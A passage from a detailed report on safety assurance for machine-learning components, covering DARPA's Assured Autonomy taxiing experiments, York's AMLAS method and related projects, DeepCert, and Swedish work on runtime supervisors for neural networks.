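where CTE is the cross-track error, the diamond means "at some time in the first ten seconds" and the box means "from then on". Boeing did not at first tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they could not aim at known holes.

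In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the relaxed requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. It did badly in the dim early morning and veered off where a crossing runway interrupted the markings. More surprisingly, it also struggled on clear afternoons. The researchers compared images and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon. When they reran the afternoon with shadows switched off in the simulator, the erratic behaviour disappeared.

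They then repeated the failed runs, giving the controller the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The controller passed every time, so the fault lay in the network. An assessor could not have learned about the shadow from an overall error rate on a test set, however tight its bound.

Retraining helped a good deal, even with no more training images than before:

| Version of TaxiNet | Runs meeting the relaxed requirement | Runs leaving the runway |
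|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random, varied scenarios | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on more evenly spread scenarios | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra weight on the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway, and it still typically strayed by several metres at the intersection. In another attempt, adding intersection images to the first retrained network's training data lowered its success rate from 82% to 73%. So a developer who finds a failure and trains on it can't assume that the component has become safer overall, and has to repeat the whole evaluation.

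Fremont and colleagues said that a 14% failure rate was not good enough for a safety-critical system, and that nobody intended this prototype for deployment. The 14% does not estimate the failure rate in real taxiing, because the scenarios covered all daylight hours evenly and let the aircraft start up to 30 degrees askew. For an assurance case, the conditions in which TaxiNet failed may be more useful than the success rate. Testing with VerifAI refuted the claim that the aircraft always stays near the centreline. A narrower claim that excludes runway intersections could become conditional evidence, provided a monitor can recognise an intersection in time.

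### An assurance case that changes in operation

The usual view in safety engineering, that an assurance case should hardly change once a system is in service, makes less sense for a system whose evidence depends on lighting conditions. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) summarise this view starkly in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*: if operation forces a change to the argument, the argument was invalid to begin with.

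Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, worked on an aircraft taxiing system under the programme. They thought it made more sense to revise the written assurance argument between missions rather than during them, because its purpose is to convince people. During a mission, the aircraft needs something it can compute with, so they proposed an "assurance measure", the probability that a particular claim is true. Their claim was that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline.

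To compute this, the researchers built a statistical model of the whole taxiing system. Its inputs are the camera image, the network's estimates of position and heading, and the output of an out-of-distribution detector, which recognises inputs unlike the training data. The model combines these with its own estimate from a moment earlier and assigns a probability to each of nine bands of possible true position. The assurance measure is the total probability of the seven bands within 2 metres. The model also predicts this measure six steps ahead, or about two seconds. The researchers chose that span based on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre limit.

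If the model puts at least 30% probability on the aircraft being too far from the centreline, the claim no longer holds. The system turns the measure into a command to continue, slow down or stop. The threshold can be this high because an aircraft 2 metres off the centreline is still on the runway, and one that stopped at every doubt would be useless. The industry partner's engineers helped set the threshold by judgement.

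One network was trained on images from clear weather and tested under an overcast sky at 12:15 pm. When the aircraft was more than 2 metres out, the network's own estimate showed this only 1% of the time, while the assurance measure detected it 99% of the time. The measure also raised false alarms in 20% of the cases where the aircraft was within the limit. In three other test conditions, with a differently trained network, the measure made no errors.

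Perfect scores on simulated images deserve some suspicion, and Asaadi and colleagues admit that their validation was not exhaustive. The model used to assure the learned component is also partly learned, since it includes 280 decision trees trained to infer position from runway images. The researchers accept that this model needs assurance of its own. They argue that it is simple enough for people to inspect and perhaps to verify formally, which is reasonable but not yet supported by evidence.

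Collins Aerospace, which led another team on Boeing's platform, relied less on understanding the network. Its *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a design in which the network may still behave unexpectedly, but monitors detect unsafe behaviour and hand control to a safer alternative. The company cited a standard for unmanned aircraft, ASTM F3269-17, that already described this arrangement, so guidance on runtime monitoring preceded the programme's trials. In phase 1, Collins Aerospace demonstrated the architecture by giving a learned component a simulated defect and letting the monitors intervene. This showed that the switch works when the monitor detects the problem, but a defect chosen by the experimenters is easier to plan for than an unforeseen condition such as a shadow.

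Revising the argument itself took longer. Asaadi and colleagues left dynamic updates to future work in 2020, and in May 2023 Denney and colleagues still listed "assurance case update" as current work. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) returns to the taxiing problem, this time at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk. It describes how obscured markings or a faulty controller could lead the aircraft off the centreline and then off the runway.

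### Proofs and probabilities for the whole loop

Errors in a single image matter less than where the aircraft ends up, and each steering command changes the next image. Engineers call an analysis that follows this cycle "closed-loop". Closed-loop analysis is difficult for taxiing because somebody has to specify every image the camera might produce.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, got around this by training a second network to generate the images. They greatly simplified the problem, using greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels. The generator took a position, a heading and two numbers for variations such as the visibility of the centreline dashes, and produced an image of what the camera would see. They connected it to the taxiing network, so that the combined network took position and heading as inputs and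 produced a steering command.

They then divided the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a neural network verification tool computed the range of steering commands the joined network could give, and they used the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft might reach next. If no chain of cells from a given starting cell leaves the runway, the aircraft is provably safe from that start. This held for any starting position on the runway with a reasonably small heading error. If the aircraft started within 10 degrees of straight, it would settle near the centre within 16 seconds.

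It is a real proof, but it covers only images that the generator can produce. The training images came from one 200-metre stretch of runway, and the researchers left other weather and times of day to later work. The proof would therefore not cover an intersection or an unfamiliar shadow of the kind that made TaxiNet fail. The researchers measured how closely the generator could reproduce its own training images. This check is useful, but it cannot reveal conditions missing from those images. In DARPA's terms, the proof is conditional evidence, and the aircraft would need a monitor to tell whether the generator could have produced the current image.

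In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues kept Boeing's full-size images but gave up on proving anything about individual ones. They counted how often the network confused one position or heading with another on 11,108 labelled images, and used those frequencies as probabilities in a simplified model of the aircraft. A program called a probabilistic model checker then computed the chance that the aircraft would leave the taxiway or turn too far.

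The network recognised the aircraft's heading in 95.7% of images where it pointed left, but in only 51.6% where it pointed right. The researchers suggest that the camera's position on the wing may explain the difference. They also added a runtime guard, which checks the pattern of activity inside the network against rules associated with large errors. The guard passed 9,125 images (82.1%), and heading accuracy was 76% on those, compared with 70% on all images. Calculated from their tables, accuracy on the rejected images was only 42%, so the guard does identify images that the network is more likely to get wrong.

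The model draws a new error at every step, using only the aircraft's current state. Three successive failures to detect that the aircraft points right therefore have a probability of \(0.484^3 \approx 0.11\). As with SMIRK's missed pedestrians, though, errors in successive frames are probably not independent, so the true figure could be much higher. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they also assume the images are representative and conditions do not drift, the same assumptions that caused problems for MLEAP. Computing time also limited the analysis. Checking 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second, but with confidence intervals around the result, the team could not get past four steps in two hours.

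The paper also presents the method as a possible step towards filling a gap in quantitative evaluation for AI certification, and cites EASA's Issue 1. This is slight evidence that EASA's list reached researchers outside its own contract, though the citation comes in the conclusion and the method builds on the team's earlier work.

*SAVER* (2024) shows how a less forgiving test changes the picture. Its example has the same type of aircraft, airport and steering rule as the work by Katz and colleagues, but adds random noise to the pixels. The aircraft begins 5 metres off the centreline, pointing 10 degrees away, and has 100 metres in which to come within 1 metre. For a margin of 0.1 and 99.9% confidence, the method needs

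$$n = \frac{\ln(2/0.001)}{2 \times 0.1^2} \approx 380.05,$$

so 381 simulated runs. The aircraft did not meet the requirement with 90% likelihood. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, which had no added noise and a different target, but it does show how little a guarantee about taxiing says until someone spells out the images and the tolerance.

### The demonstrations and the missing scores

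The programme was to run for four years from spring 2018. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) covers the first 18 months and describes tests in the air, on land and under water. Boeing tested on the ground, using a simulator and a small test aircraft. When somebody obscured or disturbed the camera feed, the assurance software stopped the aircraft until it could safely resume. The software also steered the aircraft around obstacles it detected.

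HRL Laboratories worked with an Army research centre on the Polaris MRZR, a light military vehicle. Its software sorted laser measurements into ground and obstacles, using a method with computer-checked proofs of some properties. Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an undersea vehicle that inspected structures on the seabed without a map. Vanderbilt contributed ALC, a toolchain for designing, training and verifying learned components and collecting the results. DARPA reports that the undersea vehicle needed much less time and energy for its mission, but this performance gain is little evidence of safety.

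About two and a half years after the brief, these trials took methods to the second step towards usable evidence. But DARPA gives no figures for the measures in Neema's table, and Neema said important work remained before the technologies would be eligible for real-world deployment. Phase 2 was meant to improve scalability and robustness to changes in the environment.

The abstract of a later briefing, *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, lists a toolbox, workshops, publications and a competition for neural network verification tools. It doesn't report how many dimensions the tools could handle or how many trials they saved, so neither account shows whether any phase met its targets. The papers on taxiing give some indication of scalability. Katz and colleagues and Păsăreanu and colleagues each described the aircraft's state with only two variables, position and heading, and still had to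 simplify the camera heavily. For phase 3, the program hoped to reach 100 dimensions with four to six learned components. Neither paper was a progress report on the targets, though, and other teams may have got further.

### Who directed the tool builders

The published record suggests that the owners of the vehicles had more influence than the teams building assurance cases. DARPA describes the successful collaborations as "led by evaluation teams" at Boeing, Northrop Grumman and the Army centre. Neema's brief had already given the platform teams considerable influence, because they defined the challenge problems that everyone else would work on.

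The research papers fit this. Boeing gave Fremont and colleagues the 1.5-metre requirement, while the 2-metre limit used by Asaadi and colleagues came from professional pilots whom their industry partner had consulted. Păsăreanu and colleagues, also on the advice of an industrial partner, used the edge of the taxiway, 8 metres from the centreline. If one assurance case had been directing all this work, one would expect a single claim with a single tolerance, or at least an explanation of how the three fit together. A run that stays within 8 metres may well violate the 1.5-metre claim, so an assessor can't simply add these results up. (The 2023 paper may owe little to the programme's management, so the first two tolerances are the fairer comparison.)

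The division was less sharp in practice than on Neema's slides. DARPA encouraged proposals that combined tools, monitors and assurance cases, and some teams combined them. Collins Aerospace worked on verification and monitors alongside assurance cases that a computer could check. Vanderbilt University describes software that uses the design-time assurance case to judge whether the original guarantees still hold during operation. In teams like these, the people responsible for the assurance case could direct their colleagues' work without any paper mentioning it.

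There is a better case that the programme steered the research as a whole. The brief came before the work and DARPA paid for it, so this claim easily passes the tests on dates and funding. Some of the output also matches the brief closely. Neema had asked for ways to generate assurance cases automatically from design descriptions, and *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020) acknowledges the programme's support.

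However, several of the central ideas predated DARPA's 2017 brief. Denney and Pai had published on dynamic safety cases with a third author in 2015, and Neema's slide on the subject credits its illustration to NASA's Ames Research Center, where Denney and Pai worked. Collins Aerospace cites a 2013 Air Force study of runtime assurance. As with EASA and Daedalean, researchers helped define the gap they then received money to fill. DARPA probably expanded this work and gave it common test problems, but it would be an overstatement to say that the brief set its direction.

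### What lasted

The shared test problem, aircraft taxiing, may have been the programme's most lasting product. Katz and colleagues had funding from NASA and the National Science Foundation and acknowledge no DARPA programme, but they chose the problem partly because others had begun to use it as a benchmark. *VeriX* (2022) used it to test a method for explaining which pixels a network relies on. The problem came with images, a simulator and a plausible safety claim, so researchers who did not follow military work could use it.

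It is less clear what became of the tools. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal's *Continual Assurance of Learning-Enabled, Cyber-Physical Systems (LE-CPS)* promises wide availability to commercial and defence users, but that doesn't mean anyone will maintain the tools or that an assessor will accept their results. AdvoCATE, a tool Denney and Pai worked on for building assurance cases, attracted some interest from regulators. According to NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), the Federal Aviation Administration and the US nuclear regulator had both received briefings on it, and companies had asked for copies. Those briefings were not certification decisions, and neither the portal nor NASA's article records an approval that relied on these tools. The two sources also don't show which tools people still maintained or used for certification in 2025 and 2026.

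The Army had an obvious use for a clear account of the remaining work. In *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, one of whom was from the Army Research Laboratory, credit the programme with advances in formal methods and runtime monitoring. They add that the outstanding gaps will remain unclear unless the field makes a coordinated effort to fit such methods into the wider engineering process. They also found no framework for comparing how thorough or effective the new techniques were. DARPA had given its assurance-case teams a similar task to developing one.

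DARPA later started ANSR (Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning), a programme that combines neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. Its timing and subject alone don't establish that DARPA justified it by the gaps Assured Autonomy left, because many researchers wanted to combine the two approaches for reasons unrelated to assurance. Those gaps are still a plausible motive, since TaxiNet's failures all came from the network rather than the handwritten controller.

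## The University of York's list of barriers, its projects and AMLAS

The University of York began with a list of problems that could leave a regulator unable to tell a safe system from an unsafe one, whereas DARPA began with a brief for new tools. York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme ran from 2018 to 2023 and cost £12 million, funded by Lloyd's Register Foundation and the university, according to the university's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*. In July 2018 the programme drew up a list of "critical barriers to assurance and regulation" to focus its calls for projects. Its authors stated that the list rested on expert judgement, so other experts might well have written a different one.

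The University of York's *Critical Barriers to Assurance and Regulation (C-BARs)* defines a barrier as a problem that somebody must solve to avoid certain risks, such as an unsafe system going into use or a safe one staying out of it. There are 14 barriers, and four of them bear most directly on the evidence for learned components:

- Training and testing: how can a developer show that the data cover enough of the environment to justify controlled use?
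- Validation: what are effective ways to validate the AI components, and can anyone measure how much of the environment the validation covered?
- Verification: what are effective ways to verify them, by testing or by proof, and can anyone measure coverage of "the learnt decision space"?
- Simulation: when does it provide enough evidence, alone or with other methods, to allow controlled use?

The others include handing control back to a human, explaining decisions, and keeping a human monitor's attention.

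These questions are so broad that almost any paper on neural networks could claim to address "verification" as York worded it, which makes the list a weak test of whether a project addressed the gap. EASA, by contrast, asked for three guarantees, and one can check whether MLEAP delivered them. York's most pointed remark on the page, in a note at the end, is that regulators sometimes approve a system because nobody has an agreed way to assess it and the rules therefore give no grounds for rejecting it.

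In July 2026 the page still listed the same 14 barriers. The programme had closed more than two years earlier, so perhaps nobody was maintaining the page.

### What the vehicle and aviation projects delivered

The programme funded 26 demonstrator projects. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review* puts the total at more than £5.5 million, an average of a little over £210,000 per project. EASA spent several times that average on MLEAP.

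Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, reviewed 22 of the projects. Seven were in health and social care, four concerned road vehicles and two concerned aviation. The review reproduces the projects' descriptions of their own work, from which one can infer the nearest barrier:

| Project | What the team did | Nearest barrier |
|---|---|---|
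| SafeSCAD | Trained a network to predict how a distracted driver will take back control, and applied formal analysis to it | Handover, verification |
| ATM | Rated driving systems by whether the paths that led to catastrophic accidents resembled paths that people commonly take | Risk acceptance, validation |
| SAX | Studied which explanations users, developers and regulators need, and developed algorithms to generate them | Explanations |
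| TIGARS | Looked for assurance gaps in an experimental vehicle and tried methods for closing them | Verification, simulation |
| SAFEMUV | Developed a way to assess the robustness of teams of inspection drones, moving from simulation to the laboratory and then outdoors | Simulation, validation |
| WIZARD | Developed a cheaper way to prototype and test automated decision tools for air traffic control | Validation |

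None of the six projects was mainly about whether training data cover the environment, though that barrier is probably the most specific to machine learning. Money may be part of the reason, since £210,000 pays for few labelled images of conditions such as wet roads. The teams mostly delivered methods and studies, and the project descriptions don't mention any regulator relying on the results to approve anything.

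SafeSCAD is a slightly awkward answer to the handover barrier because it adds another learned component to determine whether a driver is ready, and that component also needs assurance. The team evidently saw this, because it used formal analysis to quantify the network's aleatory uncertainty, which more data would not remove. Preston and colleagues object that the team called its framework "human-centred" and involved users in the evaluation, but did not examine the wider setting in which the driver and the car interact. Only one of the 22 projects, on ambulance calls, applied a method for doing that. One of those colleagues, Habli, also co-wrote AMLAS, so this criticism comes from inside the programme.

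### TIGARS and the golf cart

TIGARS stands for "Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS", so of all the projects it should show most clearly whether naming a gap leads to closing it. The consultancy Adelard led the work, with City, University of London, two Japanese universities and Witz Corporation. Adelard's *TIGARS* names the UK's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure as a joint funder, so York did not pay for all of it. At an opening workshop, the British and Japanese partners identified gaps in an experimental vehicle. They took at most some headings from the barriers list and wrote the detailed gaps themselves.

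Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) reported the results in a series of technical notes, *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*. Their main conclusion on formal verification was negative. They judged that pointwise robustness, which is checked one input at a time and made up most of what MLEAP could later verify, gives no support to a claim that the whole vehicle is robust. They also thought that some learned components, including those for vision, might be "intrinsically unverifiable" against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety. Planning components looked more promising, because engineers may be able to write down what a plan must never do. The gap was partly a lack of safety specifications suited to machine learning, so the team recommended that researchers develop these first, and then the techniques to prove them.

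Static analysis checks a program's code for errors without running it. It can't do much with a neural network's weights, but a network relies on a lot of ordinary software to load images, rescale them and pass them on. A bug in that software, such as a script that swaps the red and blue channels, can spoil the network's answers even if the network itself is sound. Bloomfield and colleagues showed that static analysis tools can build confidence in this supporting software. However, much of it is written in Python, where the type of value a variable holds is determined only when the program runs. They found no formally based tools for analysing such code, a gap specific enough that one could tell when someone had closed it. Until such tools exist, they recommended that companies consider rewriting safety-critical parts in a language that existing tools can verify.

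The simulation trials used a golf cart whose speed control relied on a stereo camera, a lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and YOLO, a network that detects and labels objects. Early in the cart's development, the team tested it in ViViD, a fully virtual road, and in a small room where the real cart drove on rollers towards printed panels of people and cars. Some scenarios came from the design specification, and others from a safety analysis of failures, performance limits and misuse.

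The ViViD team struggled mainly with time. The lidar simulation was too slow to run in full, so they kept only the front 15 degrees on either side. Even on a powerful machine, the simulator got through about 57 seconds of data in a minute, so a ten-minute run would end half a minute late. The timing also varied from test to test, so nobody could repeat a run exactly. This undermines regression testing, in which engineers rerun old tests after changing the system to see what the change broke. If a test now fails, the cause may be the change or the timing.

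In the test room, the team ran into quite different trouble:

- YOLO often labelled the panel with the car on it as a "bed", probably because of the white space around the picture. It labelled some spare equipment as a "fridge". It detected the car so rarely that experiments on following a vehicle were almost impossible.
- With an object at a fixed and safe distance, the system sometimes judged it too close and sent a brake command. After one such command the cart could not accelerate again until it had stopped completely.
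- The lidar was supposed to act as a safety monitor for the camera's blind spot, but it missed an obstacle there or measured its distance poorly. The team moved the obstacle to where the lidar could detect it. The logs then showed that the cart should still have stopped much earlier than it did.

The low detection rate, the failure to accelerate after a brake command and the missed obstacle in the blind spot had not appeared in ViViD. The object detection software's distance estimates scattered widely in both sets of tests, particularly for close objects. To prevent needless stops, the team proposed braking only after several brake signals in a row, which would also delay necessary stops. If the camera delivered ten frames a second, waiting for a third signal would add a fifth of a second, and a vehicle travelling at 10 metres a second would cover another 2 metres before braking.

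Many of the issues had much more to do with the test equipment than with machine learning. That is a bigger problem for an assessor than the bed, because even when tests gave the expected results, "it is not clear if we can trust them", as Bloomfield and colleagues put it. York had asked when simulation provides enough evidence. For this cart, neither the simulator nor the test room was enough on its own. The simulator missed three problems that appeared in the test room, and the small test room distorted the cart's distances and timing.

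TIGARS identified gaps rather well but closed few of them, which is understandable for a small project. The team recommended that developers establish confidence in their simulators, but said it was an open question how to combine simulation with the other evidence. The specifications and the Python tools remained recommendations. The team also mapped each of its notes onto sections of York's Body of Knowledge, the programme's online guidance, so its work could feed back into the method.

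### AMLAS stage by stage

AMLAS, which Hawkins and colleagues published in February 2021, is York's most influential product in this area. It applies to one learned component and is written mainly for supervised learning completed before the component is used. Each of its six stages ends with an argument pattern, a template that the developer fills in with claims and evidence about the component.

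| Stage | Claim to support | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | In its defined environment, the component satisfies the safety requirements that the wider system places on it | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component |
| 2. Safety requirements | The requirements on the model are a valid translation of those on the component, and the model satisfies them | Expert reviews or simulations of the translation; verification results from stage 5 |
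| 3. Data | The data for development, internal testing and verification are sufficient | Data requirements and their justification; a log of how the team generated the data; validation results |
| 4. Learning | The team developed the model adequately | Internal test results; a log of the choices of model, settings and process |
| 5. Verification | The model meets each safety requirement on inputs that the developers did not use | Test results, proofs or both; a log showing independence from development |
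| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its requirements inside the system and in operation | Integration tests on realistic scenarios; a log of expected errors and how the system handles them |

The scoping argument includes an explicit assumption that the wider safety process set the right requirements for the component. If it did not, a developer could complete all six stages correctly and have a sound argument that the component meets the wrong requirements.

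At the second stage, the developer must write requirements for both performance and robustness. For a pedestrian detector, a performance requirement might be to identify whether a person is present with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and a robustness requirement might be to identify people whatever their pose. An overall score can hide the more dangerous errors. For example, reading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is much more dangerous than reading it as 30 mph.

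The data need to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. To check completeness, Hawkins and colleagues suggest dividing the operating conditions into categories and looking for empty combinations. In their example, a network has to recognise 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of occlusion (how much of the sign something hides). That makes

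$$43 \times 7 \times 7 \times 8 = 16{,}856$$

combinations. The check might reveal that there is no image of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Add five levels of dirt on the lens, and there are 84,280 combinations to fill.

The verification data come from a team that tries to break the model with realistic but difficult cases. The team keeps those cases secret from the developers, who could otherwise train the network to pass the particular tests without fixing the underlying weakness. The fourth stage depends more on records of good practice and is easier to satisfy, because developers can keep careful records while building a mediocre network.

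At the fifth stage, the developer must verify every safety requirement at least once, by testing, formal verification or both. Two supporting claims are very important. The first, which failed in the golf cart trials, is that the test platform represents the operational one. The second is that the mathematical model behind a proof represents the trained network and its surroundings. AMLAS includes both claims in its pattern, but they are "not developed further as part of this guidance".

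Deployment adds monitors for the assumptions behind the evidence. If a car's pedestrian detector is meant for daylight, for instance, the car should measure the light and hand back control when it gets too dark (which brings the developer back to the handover barrier). The system must also tolerate some errors. In one of the examples, a detector with 80% accuracy on single frames decides by majority over a series of frames. With five frames and independent errors, the majority would be right

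$$10(0.8)^3(0.2)^2 + 5(0.8)^4(0.2) + (0.8)^5 \approx 0.942$$

of the time. If the same shadow hides the pedestrian in all five frames, the vote gains nothing. Hawkins and colleagues don't discuss independence in this example, although TIGARS had already warned developers not to assume that the failures of different components are independent.

### From the 2019 survey to DeepCert

Much of the thinking behind these stages had appeared two years earlier in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019). For each stage of developing a learned component, the survey set out what the evidence should achieve, reviewed the available methods and identified open challenges. AMLAS takes its four data properties from this survey, along with its distinction between performance and robustness. Calinescu and Paterson worked on both documents, and Ashmore reviewed a draft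 of AMLAS. The survey therefore clearly influenced AMLAS, though largely through people involved in both.

Two of the survey's challenges reappear in later work at York. One is the completeness of data, which AMLAS addresses by counting combinations. Hawkins and colleagues concede that completeness is impossible for most practical systems, and they ask the developer to explain why the missing combinations don't matter. An assessor can inspect that explanation, but nobody has shown how to tell whether the categories were right. MLEAP still had no tool for this in 2024.

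The other challenge is robustness to things that actually happen in front of a camera. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, cite the survey when they explain why this needs a new method, and they had funding from a project of the York programme. Earlier verification tools mostly proved that a network's answer survives any small change to the pixels. Fog changes every pixel by a lot, but it does so in a regular way. If \(x\) is the value of a pixel, \(C\) the colour of the haze and \(\varepsilon\) its strength from 0 to 1, the hazy pixel is

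$$x' = (1-\varepsilon)\,x + \varepsilon\, C.$$

At \(\varepsilon = 0\) the image is unchanged, and at \(\varepsilon = 1\) it is one flat colour. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image contains 3,072 numbers, but a single number, \(\varepsilon\), controls the haze. DeepCert also has formulas for blur and contrast.

To find how much haze can be added to an image before the network misclassifies it, DeepCert first tests a haze level of \(\varepsilon = 0.5\). If the network is still right, DeepCert tests 0.75 next, and if not, 0.25. It keeps halving the interval until the width is below 0.002, which takes nine steps. DeepCert can instead use Marabou, a formal verification tool, to check every haze level up to a limit at once. Marabou either finds a level at which the network misclassifies the image or proves that there is none.

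The team tried the method on six networks that read German speed-limit signs. The network with the highest accuracy on clear images (98.8%) fell behind one with 98.4% once the haze level exceeded about 0.7. A network that performed relatively well with haze did poorly with contrast. Judged by its score alone, one class of sign seemed almost immune to haze, but only because both of the best networks assigned a completely blank image to that class. Going by the order of the signs in the paper, they would report a limit of 50 km/h in a total white-out.

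The formal results also show why the older pixel-based measure can mislead. For one image, changing the pixels by 0.002 of their full range could fool the first of two small networks, while fooling the second took a change of 0.006. The second was therefore more robust by that measure, but the first withstood more haze, up to 0.623 compared with 0.525. For another image, both networks had the same pixel score, but one tolerated twice as much haze as the other. This is direct evidence for the complaint in TIGARS and AMLAS that pixel-level guarantees reveal little about how a network handles weather.

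On the speed signs, testing and proof gave the same haze limit for all 30 images that the team checked with both. In a second study, on small photographs of animals and vehicles, the two methods disagreed on one image. Testing put the limit at 0.365, but Marabou found an error at 0.0723, so an assessor who relied on the test would have overstated the safe range fivefold. The network gave a wrong answer at 0.0723, was right again by 0.18, and became consistently wrong only at a higher level. The test missed the first error because its halving search found a correct answer at 0.25 and then checked only higher levels.

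That is a good result for formal verification, but on a very small scale. The formal checks used the simplest networks, and those in the second study classified fewer than half of the clear images correctly. Marabou handled only the haze, and the team left raindrops, which affect part of an image, to future work.

The haze level \(\varepsilon\) also doesn't determine visibility by itself, because in the standard model of fog it depends on the distance to the object as well as the density of the fog. A level of 0.623 corresponds to a visibility of roughly 150 metres if the sign is 50 metres away, but roughly 60 metres if it is 20 metres away. A safety case would have to convert \(\varepsilon\) to visibility before anyone could compare the result with an operational design domain. DeepCert was published, which is the first step towards usable evidence, but it was tested on benchmark images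 of 32 by 32 pixels rather than on a realistic system.

### Organising evidence or directing research

AMLAS can be read as a way to organise evidence. It sets out which claims a developer should make and where the evidence belongs, and mostly relies on existing techniques to produce that evidence. Its examples of verification include DeepXplore, DeepTest and the proofs about ACAS Xu. Its illustration of a system architecture comes from Asaadi and colleagues' work on a taxiing aircraft, which was part of DARPA's programme. On this view, AMLAS would improve as a result of research that was happening anyway.

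The opposite view is that organising evidence well shows where it is missing. AMLAS specifies claims much more precisely than the barriers list does, and a researcher could take a claim such as "the test platform is representative" as a problem to solve. Hawkins and colleagues also state what would count as an answer. They reject a proof about pixel values unless someone can translate it into terms that are meaningful in operation. DeepCert, published a month later, goes some way towards providing that translation.

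But DeepCert doesn't cite AMLAS, and the two appeared only a month apart, so it could hardly have been a response. The survey is a more plausible influence, since it came first and DeepCert cites it. However, DeepCert cites it alongside three other works that were not about assurance methods, and credits other researchers with starting on the same kind of problem. Paterson also helped write the survey, so he may have been continuing an interest of his own. York's money presumably made the work easier, but the same research community wrote down what it thought was missing and then worked on some of it.

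So far, AMLAS seems to have helped organise safety evidence more than it has guided new research. In its clearest outside application, it provided the structure for the safety case of SMIRK, a Swedish braking system. In 2022 York added SACE, a companion method for the whole autonomous system, which covers some of what AMLAS leaves to others. SACE is also guidance, however, and doesn't supply a technique for producing any of the missing evidence.

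AMLAS has spread well as guidance. In 2021 its authors still planned to validate it through case studies. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) works through a safety case for an object detector in a self-driving car and reports applications in healthcare, the car industry and aerospace. It also reports that AMLAS has supported policy and industry guidance for defence, healthcare and cars. This would put AMLAS at the third step, adoption in guidance, although the people reporting this wrote the method, and a document can draw on AMLAS without accepting it as a means of compliance. The University of York lists 169 peer-reviewed papers and contributions to 14 research, regulatory and standards publications among the programme's results, but no vehicle or aircraft that went into service on the basis of an AMLAS safety case.

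## Safety cases for pedestrian detection in Sweden and Germany

The most thorough outside trial of York's method was on SMIRK, the Swedish braking system. Around the same time, a far larger German project, KI Absicherung (roughly "safeguarding AI"), worked on a safety argument for the same function, pedestrian detection by a neural network. The Swedish team published its work down to individual error counts, so outsiders can check its conclusions, and at least one of those conclusions doesn't hold up.

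### What the Swedish workshops asked for

The Swedish work began in 2016 with SMILE, a project in which the research institute RISE joined Volvo's truck and car companies and two engineering firms, QRTech and Semcon. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, describe its six workshops with car industry experts, along with a review of 64 papers and a survey of 49 practitioners. The workshops used a camera that detects animals as their running example, and participants kept returning to questions that ISO 26262, the established car safety standard, left open:

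- Does a neural network count as a software unit or as a component?
- Can a developer treat a misclassification as a hardware failure, and do the standard's targets for hardware failures then apply?
- The standard demands complete test coverage, but what is that for a network?
- Which accuracy metric belongs in the requirements, and should it also set the target for verification?

Volvo makes both cars and trucks, so participants also wondered how far they could reuse images from a car's camera to train a network for a truck, whose camera sits much higher.

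In the survey, only 10 of the 49 respondents thought their organisation was well prepared to verify safety-critical machine learning. Respondents rated simulated test cases as the most promising solution, whereas the reviewed papers mostly proposed formal methods, control theory and probabilistic methods. None of the papers' solutions addressed how to write requirements or integrate learned and conventional components. The respondents came largely from the project's own network and from LinkedIn groups, so the percentages mean little, but the mismatch with the literature is still interesting.

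The team decided to pursue a "safety cage", a runtime monitor that checks whether each input resembles the training data. If it doesn't, the monitor hands control to a "safe track", conventional software that doesn't use machine learning. Workshop participants strongly encouraged this approach, and the team announced it as the next step before doing most of the work. Half of the projects' funding was public and half came from industry, which suggests that the companies wanted an answer.

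It is less clear that the workshops changed anyone's mind. Other researchers had already proposed safety cages for cars, and the SMILE researchers gave the idea particular attention in the discussions. A safety cage also leaves most of the four questions unanswered. It may make an unreliable network safer to use, but an assessor still wouldn't know what full coverage of a network would be.

### Supervisors that reject unfamiliar inputs

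The SMILE researchers call such a monitor a supervisor. In *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019) found that developers had mostly tested each earlier supervisor on a selected scenario with a single metric. They proposed a common framework of four data sets, arranged into six test cases, with seven metrics. Without a common framework like this, an assessor can't compare two supervisors, or tell whether one that separates road signs from photographs of animals would also separate a child from a traffic cone.

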